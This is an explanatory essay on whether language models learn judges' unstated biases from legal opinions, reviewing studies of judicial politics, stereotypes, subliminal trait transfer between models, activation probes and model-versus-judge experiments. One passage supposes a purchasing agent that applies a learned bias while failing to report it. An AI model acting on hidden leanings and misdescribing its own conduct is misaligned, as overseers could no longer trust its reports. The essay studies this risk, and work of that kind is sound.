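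A model trained on legal commentary can learn realism as a doctrine, just as it learns the rule on late delivery. It can also learn from Spamann and Klöhn's article exactly what their 32 judges left out of their reasons. A general model is therefore likely to recognize the best-known extra-legal factors, but not necessarily to act on them. The commentary also includes Kahan and colleagues' finding that judges largely resisted the influence of their political outlook when they did legal work, so a model that took it all at face value would learn conflicting claims. Commentators write mostly about politics, race and sympathy in famous or contested cases. If courts quietly favor small suppliers in disputes about late notice, no article may have reported it, and the model would have to find the pattern in the opinions.

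### Disputes that leave no opinion

Frank's point that trial judges usually write no opinion still applies. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, observe that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons, or without any. To study the federal trial courts, Mahari and Lera (2024), in *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments*, combined a government database of about 2.5 million cases since 1970 with an archive of opinions that goes back much further. The archive had opinions for only 302,986 civil cases from those courts. The two collections do not match case for case, but the comparison suggests perhaps one case in eight leaves an opinion in the archive. Mahari and Lera also discarded cases with an unknown outcome, which they think were mostly private settlements.

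Appeals leave more text, but the federal courts of appeals designate nearly 90% of their decisions "unpublished", according to *Invisible Adjudication* (2018). The label now means that a decision does not count as precedent, and lawyers can often still find the text online. *Missing Decisions* (2021) compared the courts' own counts with the main commercial databases, Westlaw and Lexis, and found that in most circuits at least a quarter of decisions on the merits never reach them. Most of the missing decisions are unpublished.

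Varsava (2024), in *Opinion Authorship and Precedential Status*, found that federal appeals courts are more likely to publish opinions by men than by women, and by white judges than by Black judges, with other factors held constant. Opinions by women and by Black judges also receive fewer citations. A model trained mainly on published and much-cited opinions therefore learns disproportionately from white male judges, whatever their views.

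Settlements can hide a factor that strongly influences judges. In the original version of the late-notice example, courts excused 350 of 500 small suppliers and 100 of 500 large ones. Suppose buyers' lawyers know about the judges' sympathies and settle with 250 of the 350 small suppliers who would have won. Courts then write only 250 opinions about small suppliers, and excuse the late notice in 100 of them, or 40%. The gap between small and large suppliers in the opinions falls from 50 points to 20, although the judges' sympathies haven't changed. When lawyers predict the effect of an extra-legal factor more accurately, the opinions will contain less evidence of it for a model to learn from.

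Appeals judges also discuss cases with each other in private. If one of them accepts a result they opposed in return for narrower wording, the opinion will contain the narrower wording but probably no sign of the bargain.

### A judge's party in the prose

Lu and Chen ran the largest test of whether a judge's politics show in the text. They collected 318,474 opinions that US circuit judges wrote between 1891 and 2013, and trained programs to predict from each opinion whether a Democratic or a Republican president had appointed its author. Courts assign these cases more or less at random, so judges of both parties should on average face the same kinds of dispute. Lu and Chen replaced the names of people and places with neutral labels, then fine-tuned three small language models on the first 512 words of opinions from a sample of the collection. They trained a separate set of programs only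 on which earlier circuit decisions each opinion cited.

Lu and Chen report in the appendix to *Motivated Reasoning in the Field* that the language models guessed the party correctly for about 70% of opinions not used in training. The programs that used citations were correct for about 59%. When Lu and Chen shuffled the party labels at random and repeated the training, the guesses were no better than chance. The party signal in the prose grew over time. Their index of it, on which 0.5 would mean no signal, rose towards 0.8 after 1950.

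The first 512 words of an opinion usually cover the background and the facts, before most of the legal argument. If a program can predict the judge's party from that text, selective recitation of the facts is one likely reason. But a program could also score 70% in other ways. One party's appointees have outnumbered the other's for long periods and in particular circuits, so a program that identified the decade or the region from the vocabulary could do better than chance without detecting any politics. Lu and Chen also divided opinions at random between training and testing, so the same judge's opinions could appear in both, and a program might link a judge's style to that judge's party.

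An earlier study suggests that such explanations deserve weight. *Judge Vectors* (Ash and Chen, 2018) turned each circuit opinion into a list of 200 numbers that summarized its language. Ash and Chen subtracted the average for the same court, topic and year, averaged what remained for each judge, and plotted the judges on a chart. Judges born in the same decade clustered together, but Democratic and Republican appointees were scattered at random. The lack of a party pattern is fairly weak evidence, because a two-dimensional chart discards most of the information in 200 numbers and because, as Ash and Chen point out, ideology may show in phrases more than in single words. Still, their method removed differences between periods and courts, which Lu and Chen's accuracy figures do not adjust for.

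Even a real party signal in an opinion's prose need not have affected who won. Dumas explains in *Detecting Ideology in Judicial Language* that a judge's party may influence the vote without influencing the discussion of precedent. Party could also influence the writing but not the vote, which would reconcile Lu and Chen with Kahan and colleagues.

Two of Lu and Chen's other results show judges' writing and votes diverging. On panels with judges from both parties, the party signal was weaker by 0.032 in the prose and 0.038 in the citations, but judges were 0.6 percentage points more likely to dissent. They seem to have written more cautiously in front of political opponents. When a Supreme Court seat became vacant, judges on the president's shortlist cited precedents along more partisan lines, with no detectable change in how often they dissented. Ambition may explain those citations better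 than any influence of politics on the rulings.

Dickinson's results suggest that ideology is much fainter than doctrine in Supreme Court opinions. A standard database labels each of the Court's decisions as liberal or conservative. Dickinson trained a simple word-counting program to recover that label from 7,668 opinions, and it reached an F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.68. The same kind of program scored about 0.92 at identifying whether a case depended on constitutional law, which an opinion normally states. Because the ideology label records which side won, the program could have reached its score by detecting the result, so the score doesn't measure the judges' motives.

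Researchers often delete common words such as "and" and "or" before they analyze a text, and Dickinson mainly examines how this can distort such findings. The three standard lists of words to delete made the program slightly less accurate in all twelve tests. Deletion also makes the Constitution's Privileges and Immunities Clause indistinguishable from its Privileges or Immunities Clause, a different provision. A modern language model processes every word, so it may pick up signals that were deleted in some of this research.

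### Stereotypes and sentiment

Other researchers have looked for attitudes towards social groups. They mostly used word embeddings, an older technique that gives every word in a collection a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. Matthews, Hudzina and Sepehr (2022), in *Gender and Racial Stereotype Detection in Legal Opinion Word Embeddings*, built such vectors from more than 12 million US opinions, the oldest from 1650. They then measured how closely two groups of words, such as male and female terms, lie to two sets of attributes, such as career and family. For each word w, the test computes

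s(w) = average similarity to career words − average similarity to family words

and then compares the two groups:

d = (average s for male words − average s for female words) / standard deviation of s

The effect size, d, ranges from −2 to 2, and 0.5 counts as medium. For career and family, d was 1.75 in the legal opinions and 1.81 in general web text. White Americans' first names were closer to pleasant words than Black Americans' were (d = 0.88 in the opinions and 1.41 on the web). Male terms were also closer than female terms to words for granting a motion rather than denying it (d = 0.46). Leaving out older opinions did not remove the biases.

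These numbers show that a program can learn stereotypes from case law alone, but not that the stereotypes influenced judges' rulings. Matthews and colleagues mention that opinions print the judge's name and title, and that women account for only 12.3% of federal judicial appointments over the courts' history. A program would therefore link men with careers even if no judge held the stereotype. Words for women may lie closer to "denied" because judges were biased, or because women and men more often file different kinds of motion. Sentiment was also a poor guide to outcomes. Asian and Pacific Islander surnames lay close to pleasant words in general but also close to negative words from a specifically legal list.

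*Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) connects judges' wording to their votes. The researchers built separate word vectors from the majority opinions of each of 139 circuit judges, and scored how strongly each judge's language linked men with careers and women with families. Because cases are assigned almost at random, they could compare how high-scoring and low-scoring judges voted. A judge whose score was one standard deviation higher was 4.1 percentage points more likely to vote against expanding women's rights. Such a judge was also 1 percentage point more likely to reverse a trial judge who was a woman, relative to one who was a man.

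This is better evidence than a stereotype in a pooled collection, because it links a judge's language to that judge's behavior. It does not show that the language causes the votes, since both may come from an attitude. That attitude overlaps with general conservatism, as high-scoring judges also voted somewhat more conservatively in divisive cases that had nothing to do with gender. The effect is also modest. Ash, Chen and Ornaghi needed a judge's collected opinions to measure it, and a reader could learn very little from a single opinion.

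Results for sentiment are less convincing. Ash, Chen and Galletta, in *Measuring Judicial Sentiment*, scored circuit opinions from 1961 to 2013 for warmth towards 19 groups, including Black people, women, businesses and labor unions. Their score for an opinion's sentiment towards a group multiplies two numbers for every sentence, and adds up the results:

score = sum over sentences of (how positive the sentence is × how closely it concerns the group)

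Sentiment towards Black people was generally negative, and more so on panels whose members were all white, all male or all Republican appointees. But all-Republican panels also wrote more warmly about Democrats, and all-male panels more warmly about women, which makes the first result harder to read as a sign of prejudice. Ash, Chen and Galletta advise caution with such evidence. One problem is that a sentence about guards beating a Black prisoner lowers the score even in an opinion that rules for the prisoner, because the sentence is negative and concerns a Black person.

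### Early citations and later rulings

Mahari and Lera looked for signs of unstated reasons in the precedents that trial judges cite. They took the first 10% of each judge's cases, counted the judge's citations to the most popular precedents, and compressed the counts into 30 numbers. A program used those numbers to predict whether plaintiffs would win that judge's later cases. They balanced the test so that guessing would score 50%. When the program was most confident, it was right more than 65% of the time.

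Some judges were much more predictable than others. Of 224 judges with enough later cases, 22 were more predictable than chance would normally allow, and two were unpredictable to the same degree. Chance alone would have put about 11 in each group. After correcting for the number of tests, Mahari and Lera conclude that between 6% and 8% of judges systematically rely on extraneous factors.

That conclusion goes further than the data. The two citations that mattered most in civil rights cases were to *Anderson v. Liberty Lobby* and *Celotex v. Catrett*, Supreme Court decisions from 1986 that tend to help defendants end a case before trial. Judges who cited these decisions unusually often also ruled for plaintiffs unusually rarely. Those judges may have disliked plaintiffs, or they may have held a sincere view of when a case is too weak for trial, which is ordinary legal reasoning. Mahari and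 Lera acknowledge that a judge's court probably influences citations as well. The pattern could also arise because only some rulings come with written opinions. A judge who writes an opinion when dismissing a claim, but not when letting a plaintiff go on to a jury or a settlement, will look hostile to plaintiffs in the archive even if the judge is not.

A language model could learn to connect those citations with losing plaintiffs, whatever causes the connection. But the cause matters for deciding whether the model has absorbed an extra-legal factor or just learned some law.

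### Comparing opinions with the case record

Comparing opinions with the full record of each case (the briefs, the evidence and the trial transcript) would provide better evidence. Readers who did not know the ruling could note from the record how large the supplier was, how badly it needed the money and whether the buyer had really waived the deadline. Researchers could then check whether the supplier's size predicts the ruling after accounting for the legal grounds, and whether a program can infer that size from the opinion.

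If size predicts the ruling but the opinion gives no clue to the size, Posner is right about that factor. If the program can recover the size from the opinion, a model could absorb the factor. If the size described in the opinion predicts the ruling but the size in the record does not, the judges would have tailored the facts, and a model could pick up a bias the judges did not have.

Experiments on judges make it easier to test whether written reasons reveal unstated ones, because the researcher knows which factor changed. One could remove every direct reference to the defendant from the written reasons in Spamann and Klöhn's study and ask readers, or a model, to guess which defendant each judge had. If they were right well over half the time, the reasons would contain a trace of the defendant that the judges did not intend. But thirty-two sets of reasons are too few to rule out a faint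 trace.

Court records are harder to assemble than opinions. Mahari and Lera could satisfactorily match only 31,222 of their opinions to the government's data on the same cases, because of scanning errors and other inconsistencies. They used those matches to train a program to classify outcomes from the text of opinions, applied it to the rest, and kept the 112,312 cases in which it was confident. Even a complete record would omit the judges' private discussions, and the record of a settled case would contain no ruling to explain.

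## Whether training picks up factors that the texts do not name

The slant researchers have measured in judges' wording can affect a model only if the model learns it in training. In the late-notice example, no judge writes that courts favor small suppliers, so a model would have to infer the pattern from hundreds of opinions. Experiments with invented data show that language models can make such inferences, at least in simple cases. It is much less certain that they do so with court records, because the experiments on legal text mostly measure something else.

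### Hidden cities and biased coins

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, training the finished model further on a small set of new examples. In one experiment, each example gave the distance between a known city and a city identified only by a code name, such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no example said so. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no single distance would identify the hidden city, and added noise to the measurements. The models trained on about 5,000 examples for each of five hidden cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, they answered correctly 56% of the time.

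Another of their experiments is closer to court records because chance affects the data. Each training example showed flips of a named coin, which landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. Telling those two rates apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so a model had to combine many examples. The models were often wrong when asked for the exact bias, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin. The team could use this difference to identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

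The models probably drew these conclusions during training rather than while answering the question. GPT-3.5 without this training essentially failed on both the cities and the coins, even when its prompt included up to 200 of the examples.

On these figures, knowing which rulings belong together is a bigger obstacle to absorption than the number of opinions. By the standard that requires 122 coin flips, about six rulings are enough to distinguish a 70% rate of excusing late notice from a 20% rate, and about twenty are enough to distinguish 60% from 30%, the rates for suppliers who only look small or large. Grouping the rulings is harder because no opinion in the late-notice example is labeled "small supplier", whereas every coin flip was labeled with its coin.

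In one task without such labels, the team picked two arithmetic functions, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", and gave the models sets of inputs and outputs without indicating which function had produced each set. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two functions from a list, they did poorly, though better than chance. So a model can follow a pattern closely and still be bad at describing it. A purchasing agent that had learned to excuse small suppliers might be equally bad at reporting that it does so.

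GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the team ran on both, and both models are long out of date, so current models can probably infer more. The team warned that ordinary training data would be harder to learn from than their special datasets, because it is more varied and most of it is irrelevant to any one pattern, though they thought the variety might also help.

### Traits passed on through numbers and paraphrases

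Unlike the cities and coins, which were facts about the world, a judge's sympathy is a fact about the writer. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up a writer's traits from text on unrelated subjects, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which a "teacher" model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues filtered out any reference to the trait and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

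Gisler and colleagues replaced the numbers with ordinary prose. Their teacher, a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences about topics such as microscopes and software updates. A second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. They compared students trained on these paraphrases with a student trained on paraphrases by a teacher with no favorite animal. Preference for dolphins was 19.1 points higher than in the comparison student, and preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. The increase was only 2 or 3 points for elephants and wolves, and was not significant for owls. Preference for dolphins was still 18.1 points higher when every original sentence was insulting to dolphins.

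This is probably the closest laboratory equivalent of a slanted judicial opinion, because the two writers convey the same content and differ only in their choice of words. If judges' sympathies affected their word choice in the same way, deleting every mention of a supplier's size would not remove the traces of those sympathies.

However, the teacher and the student in that experiment were the same model, and Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to this shared starting point. When two copies begin with identical parameters, training one to imitate the other's output, on any subject, tends to make it more like the other in general. This explanation does not cover a model like GPT-4.1 nano learning from a federal judge's opinions, because the judge and the model share no parameters.

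Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, raise a further doubt. Much fine-tuning uses a shortcut called LoRA, which freezes each of the model's original tables of parameters, W₀, and trains only a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α / r) × B × A

Here B and A are two narrow tables of numbers. The rank r sets their width, which limits how complicated a change they can make, and α sets the strength of the change. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at middling ranks, and not at all when they trained every parameter. The effect also depended on context. One student model, trained with a standard opening instruction that named it Qwen, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given that instruction and in 12.9% without it. The original model mentioned them in 8.9%. Pretraining adjusts every parameter and mixes many contexts, so on this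 evidence it should not pass on traits in the same way.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect more robust than that. They passed on a preference in Pythia-160M, a very small open model, even when they trained all its parameters. They also passed preferences between models that differed in starting parameters, pretraining data, size or design, though much more weakly. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median gain among them was 35.3 points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different design, 14% of students exceeded every control student, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

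Tang and colleagues also tested what carried the signal. They replaced the numbers in each sequence with random draws that preserved only how often the biased teacher used each number, removing any information in their order or context. The scrambled sequences still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in the Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo. A good part of the signal therefore came from how often the teacher used each number.

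Human writers differ in the same way, and a judge who sympathizes with small firms may use "hardship" or "modest" slightly more often. But a model would learn from those words in a more ordinary way, because "hardship" is associated with sympathy throughout the language. The association between a number and owls exists only because of how a particular model happens to store the two.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect beyond numbers and paraphrases, in all eight of the new fine-tuning tasks it tested. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), which measured transfer among 30 color preferences, reports that a student may also acquire a neighboring trait instead of the teacher's own. If something similar happens with legal text, a test for leniency towards small suppliers might find little even though the model had learned to favor anyone who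 seems weak.

### From one teacher to thousands of judges

In the experiments on subliminal learning, a single teacher model with one constant preference wrote all the training data. Gisler and colleagues then trained their student model on 10,000 such examples, going through the set ten times. Law reports come from thousands of judges, so a sympathy that half of them share and half oppose will largely average out. The leanings that remain are those that most judges share and those that a model can connect to a particular judge.

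French custody cases suggest that individual judges decide in patterns that a program can learn. *The Judge Variable* covers 18,937 appeal-court rulings on whether a child should live with the mother, the father or both in turn. A language model extracted the facts from each decision, and conventional statistical programs predicted the result. The best programs trained on one judge's rulings reached an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for a general program trained on 20 to 100 times as many rulings. The programs for individual judges did not predict other judges' rulings well.

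The study presents this finding as support for legal realism. The finding is good evidence that judges differ, but weaker evidence that they differ for extra-legal reasons. French law lists considerations such as the child's wishes and each parent's abilities without ranking them, so a judge who gives one of them unusual weight is using discretion the law grants. Children went to live with their mothers in 67% of the rulings, and a judge who nearly always chose the mother would be easy to predict whatever the judge's reason. The facts also come from the judges' own accounts, which may be selective.

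*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) describes training a separate model for each magistrate who decides bail in minor criminal cases in Harris County, Texas. The researchers propose to examine most closely the decisions that these models cannot explain, where the magistrate may have responded to something about the person that is missing from the court data.

Language models can learn to sound like a particular judge. In *JudgeMeNot*, Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg (2026) fine-tuned models on the Hebrew decisions of individual judges. The best method first trained a model to predict the text of a judge's decisions, then trained it on questions and answers that the researchers had generated from those decisions. Its output was closer to the judge's own in vocabulary, style and meaning than that of any rival method, and the researchers report that it was indistinguishable from human judges'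 reasoning.

These measures test how well a model imitates stated reasons. A model could match a judge's prose perfectly and still excuse suppliers the judge would not. Only its rulings in new disputes would show whether it had also learned the judge's sympathies.

### Reading legal factors inside a model

Researchers can also look for a factor inside the model. As a language model processes a passage, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Zhang and Ashley averaged these numbers over a passage to obtain a single list, h, and then trained a probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

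score = w · h + b

Training the probe sets the weights w and the constant b, and leaves the language model unchanged. If the score separates passages that contain a factor from passages that do not, including passages that were not used to train the probe, the activations carry information about that factor.

The 26 trade-secret factors include the owner taking no security measures and the defendant bribing an employee. Real cases usually combine several factors, so Zhang and Ashley had a language model write short passages with one factor each. In one passage about missing security measures, a biotech company leaves its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. Two other models checked the labels, and a human audit of 220 passages confirmed the labels on 217. The collection contained 6,992 passages with a factor and 901 without one.

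They measured each probe by its AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random passage with the factor than to a random passage without it. An AUC of 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. At the best layer for each factor, the AUC was at least 0.998 for all 26 factors in all three models. The models had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A probe may draw on thousands of activations at once, which makes it hard to see what it has found. Zhang and Ashley therefore also used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a sum of features:

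h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + constant

Each d is a fixed pattern of activations, and each f is its strength in a given passage. There may be tens of thousands of features, but training forces nearly all the strengths to be zero for any one token. The features with nonzero strengths are often easier to interpret than the raw activations. At the middle layer, a classifier that used only the best single feature for each factor had an average AUC of about 0.95, and one that used five had nearly 0.99. With five features picked at random, the AUC was 0.53 to 0.58.

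Simple word counts did almost as well, which makes these scores less impressive. A search for "access controls", for example, would find many of the passages about security. The probes may have detected the legal factor, or just the vocabulary that the passage-writing model used for it. In the smallest model, the same feature was the best sign of two different factors, that a product could be reverse-engineered and that the defendant had done so. This suggests that vocabulary, or at least subject matter, accounts for some of the result. Zhang and Ashley suggest a harder test, with passages that change the legal facts but keep nearly the same wording, for instance by having someone other than the secret's owner take the security measures.

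These factors are doctrinal, and the passages state them. Detecting an unstated extra-legal factor would therefore require a different test, such as a probe for the supplier's size in opinions that mention only who drove the delivery van.

Zhang and Ashley also did not test whether the models use the information the probes found. They suggest that future work suppress or amplify a feature while the model decides a case and see whether the ruling changes. The results so far show that certain information is present in the activations, but not whether it affects any answer.

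### Profiles of Supreme Court justices

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the leanings that interested the realists. Its benchmark, LePhilBench, uses US Supreme Court cases decided between 2005 and 2025 that produced exactly one majority opinion and one dissent. For 110 of these cases, three annotators with legal training read both opinions and answered 14 questions about each, such as whether the opinion sticks to the text of a statute or looks to its purpose, and whether it defers to the government or distrusts it. For each question, they could choose either side or answer "hard to say".

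The annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time. Ten recent models agreed with the annotators almost as often, and did best on the questions where the annotators agreed most. The question closest to party politics was whether law should favor limited government and traditional values, or an active government and progressive change. The annotators agreed on only 53% of those answers, the second-lowest rate among the 14 questions, and the models agreed with them about as often. So models can describe a judge's stated philosophy about as well as trained readers can, but both have trouble identifying politics in a single opinion.

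Zheng and colleagues then asked the models to predict whether a justice had answered yes or no to the central legal question in a case. The models saw the facts and the question, but not the justice's name or whether the justice was in the majority. Each case appeared twice, once for the author of the majority opinion and once for the author of the dissent. These two justices had given opposite answers, and a model received the same information both times, so its accuracy without further help had to be 50%.

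In a second version, the model also received a profile of the justice. To make the profile, the model first answered the 14 questions for opinions the justice had written in earlier cases. Zheng and colleagues counted one side of each question as −1 and the other as +1, then averaged the answers to each question to get 14 numbers.

| What the model receives | Correct for the majority's author | Correct for the dissent's author | Overall |
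|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and question | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| Facts, question and profile | 82.9% | 40.6% | 61.7% |

The figure of 90.9% is suspiciously high. Always giving the more common of the two answers would have matched the majority in only 57% of cases, and at least one justice dissented in every case. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly recalling what the Court had decided, even though the prompt told them not to use the actual outcome. Such recall is a problem for any experiment that tests a model on famous cases. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, a study of the European Court of Human Rights, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) avoided it by relying mainly on two older models whose training data ended before the court decided the test cases, but this limited their sample to 13 cases.

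The profile raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average, and by much more for some models than others. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 71.2%, while the weakest of the ten models scored barely above 50%. The whole gain came from dissents, but even with a profile the average model got more than half of the dissenters wrong. The models must have used some of the profile's content, because a profile that only distracted them from what they remembered would have moved both columns towards 50% without raising overall accuracy.

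A profile might work simply by revealing whether a justice is liberal or conservative. To check this, Zheng and colleagues removed the political question and kept the other 13. The gain was then 10.1 points, compared with 11.9 for the complete profile constructed in the same way. (This version gave recent opinions more weight, so its total differs slightly from the one in the table.)

The small loss does not show that politics contributed little, because two questions left in the profile could together reveal a justice's politics almost as well as the one Zheng and colleagues removed. The first was whether the Constitution's meaning is fixed or evolves. Among recent American justices, conservatives more often hold that it is fixed, and liberals that it evolves. The second was whether the law should treat everyone identically or correct for existing disadvantages. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge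 that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate. They also accept that a model might sometimes identify the justice, in which case it could be recalling a vote.

Whichever explanation is right, the prompt contained the profile and an instruction to use it where legally relevant, so the models were acting on a leaning described to them. The experiment does not show that they acquired a leaning from training on Supreme Court opinions.

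### Recognizing a factor without acting on it

GPT-4o presumably recognized which of Posner and Saran's defendants was sympathetic, but sympathy did not affect its rulings. By contrast, the models applied the unlabeled arithmetic functions almost perfectly but were bad at identifying them.

Recognition still has some value as evidence. A model's ruling cannot depend on a supplier's size if its activations contain no information about size, so a thorough search that found none would count against absorption. One failed probe would not be enough, because the information might be in a form that a simple weighted sum can't detect. A successful probe shows only that absorption is possible, because large models probably carry information about thousands of features of any case they read, including the day of the week the jars arrived, and most of it has no effect on the result.

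An experiment in the style of *Connecting the Dots* could measure both whether a model recognizes an unnamed factor and whether it acts on that factor. A researcher would write two sets of invented late-notice opinions with identical legal reasoning and the same incidental clues to the supplier's size. In one set, courts would excuse 70% of small suppliers and 20% of large ones. In the other, they would excuse 45% of each. The researcher would fine-tune one copy of a model on each set, have both copies decide new cases, and then ask each copy whether courts treat small suppliers differently.

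If the first copy excused small suppliers more often than the second, the opinions must have caused the difference, since the two copies were otherwise identical. The first copy's answer to the final question would show whether it could also report this tendency.

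## Whether sympathy, status and identity change models' legal decisions

A simpler experiment compares a finished model's rulings on two versions of a case, which requires no training. Several teams have run such comparisons since 2025, and their results seem to conflict. Models followed the law regardless of sympathy when they decided cases from earlier experiments with federal judges. In other studies, the sentences and damages that models set changed with the parties' identity or prestige.

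### How much sympathy moves judges

The main human benchmark is Spamann and Klöhn's war-crimes appeal, adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The study had about 16 judges per defendant, so the 45-point gap between the sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants has a margin of error of roughly 30 points, and the true gap could be as small as 15 points. Small studies that detect an effect also tend to overstate its size.

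Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, used the same materials to compare 31 federal judges with 91 students at elite American law schools. The students followed precedent, not sympathy. Spamann et al. (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to a larger sample of 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent on judges' decisions.

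Sympathy has had less consistent effects. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a routine car accident case. The judges had to choose which state's law applied, and the choice could determine whether a cap limited the plaintiff's damages. Half the judges decided the case as if sitting in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident governs. The other half decided it as if sitting in South Dakota, which uses a standard that leaves more to the judge's assessment, applying the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the accident and the parties' common home were in Kansas or Nebraska, and whether the file invited sympathy for the plaintiff or the defendant.

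The experiment found no evidence that sympathy affected the judges' decisions, and at best weak evidence that the law did. But with 61 judges split into two groups, it could reliably detect only a sympathy effect of about 36 percentage points or more. An effect as large as the one in the war-crimes appeal therefore looks doubtful in ordinary accident cases, but the experiment could easily have missed a smaller one.

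In an early draft, Klerman and Spamann mentioned their unexpected finding that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap. These judges may have thought it fair for an injured person to recover the whole loss. An experiment that varies sympathy would miss this intuition, because a judge who favors full compensation for everybody treats likeable and unlikeable plaintiffs alike. Alternatively, some judges may have found the choice-of-law question tedious and left the damages as they were.

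### GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the judges' cases

GPT-4o showed the same pattern as the students on the war-crimes appeal. Posner and Saran tried to change this through prompting, with "little success" according to the January 2025 version of their paper and none according to the October revision.

Posner and Saran then tested models on the car accident case in *Silicon Formalism* (2026). According to passages that readers quoted on the technology forum Hacker News, OpenAI's GPT-5 made "no errors at all", and Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law in every condition. Some other models sometimes departed from the law, as the judges had. Posner and Saran think newer models are clearly becoming more formalist.

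| Case | Who decided | Effect of the law | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| War-crimes appeal | 31 federal judges | None detected | Large |
| War-crimes appeal | 91 law students | Strong | None detected |
| War-crimes appeal | GPT-4o | Strong | None detected |
| Car accident | 61 federal judges | Weak at best | None detected |
| Car accident | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Decided every ruling | None possible, since every ruling followed the law |

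Discussions of the second study often compare GPT-5's 100% with a figure of 52% for the judges. On a question with two possible answers, judges could score close to 50% either by guessing or by always giving the same answer. For example, if the law required a cap in half of the versions and every judge awarded full compensation in all of them, exactly half of the rulings would match the law. Klerman and Spamann's remark about full compensation suggests that something like this accounts for much of the figure. Sympathy does not explain it, since they found no sympathy effect.

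The gap may also exaggerate the difference in legal skill. One Hacker News reader objected that federal judges hand technical questions like this one to their clerks, and that most have not done such an analysis themselves in decades. Another asked GPT-5 whether its training data included the original study. Its answer was no, but a model's answer to that question is very weak evidence. The data could have included the study, since Klerman and Spamann had circulated a draft by January 2021.

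A more basic limit is that these experiments cover only two disputes. Running a model a thousand times on one case file measures very precisely what it does with that file, but still samples only one dispute. Sympathy did not change the leading models' decisions in either case, and both cases gave the model a legal ground that clearly favored one outcome.

### Whether departing from a standard is an error

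The 100% also depends on how an error is defined. Posner and Saran use Klerman and Spamann's definition, under which any departure from the law is an error. They add that such departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness", because a judge applying a standard may be using the discretion it gives.

South Dakota's test requires the court to weigh a dispute's connections with each state, so a judge who gives unusual weight to one connection is still applying the test. Eric Alston and William Lehr, in an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), call this imprecision, meaning that the standard does not settle the outcome even when nobody disputes the facts. If the South Dakota version was such a case, the judges who disagreed with the expected answer made no mistake, and GPT-5 treated a standard as though it were a rule.

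This defence is much weaker for Wyoming. A judge there has to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, which was given in the case file. Judges departed from the law under this rule too, though perhaps less often; the difference between the two states was not statistically significant. Some Hacker News readers argued that a common-law system has no legally correct outcomes, because judges make the law case by case. Another replied that lower courts almost always have precedent, and that following it is the correct outcome. That reply seems right for a routine accident in Wyoming.

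Posner and Saran open *Judge AI* by asking whether GPT-4o's closer adherence to the law made it better or worse than the human judges, and suggest that the answer depends more on old questions of jurisprudence than on progress in AI. A legal realist might say that the judges who ignored the cap were correcting a harsh law.

The dispute over discretion matters less for whether models absorb extra-legal factors than for whether they rule correctly. A researcher must know the right answer to score a ruling as an error, but can test for sympathy by changing a fact that everyone agrees is irrelevant and comparing the rulings. Posner and Saran's finding that sympathy did not affect GPT-4o therefore holds under any view of discretion, while the claim that GPT-5 outperformed federal judges depends on which view one takes.

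### Law or justice on request

The broadest evidence for formalism comes from Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*. They ran six experiments using short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with justice in the particular circumstances. They gave the cases to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, as well as to laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, and collected about 50,000 decisions.

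A deserving party made people somewhat more willing to bend the rule, and the rule made them somewhat less willing to do what seemed just. The models, however, largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their written reasons when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the rule when told to decide by justice. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents changed people's decisions but had little effect on the models'.

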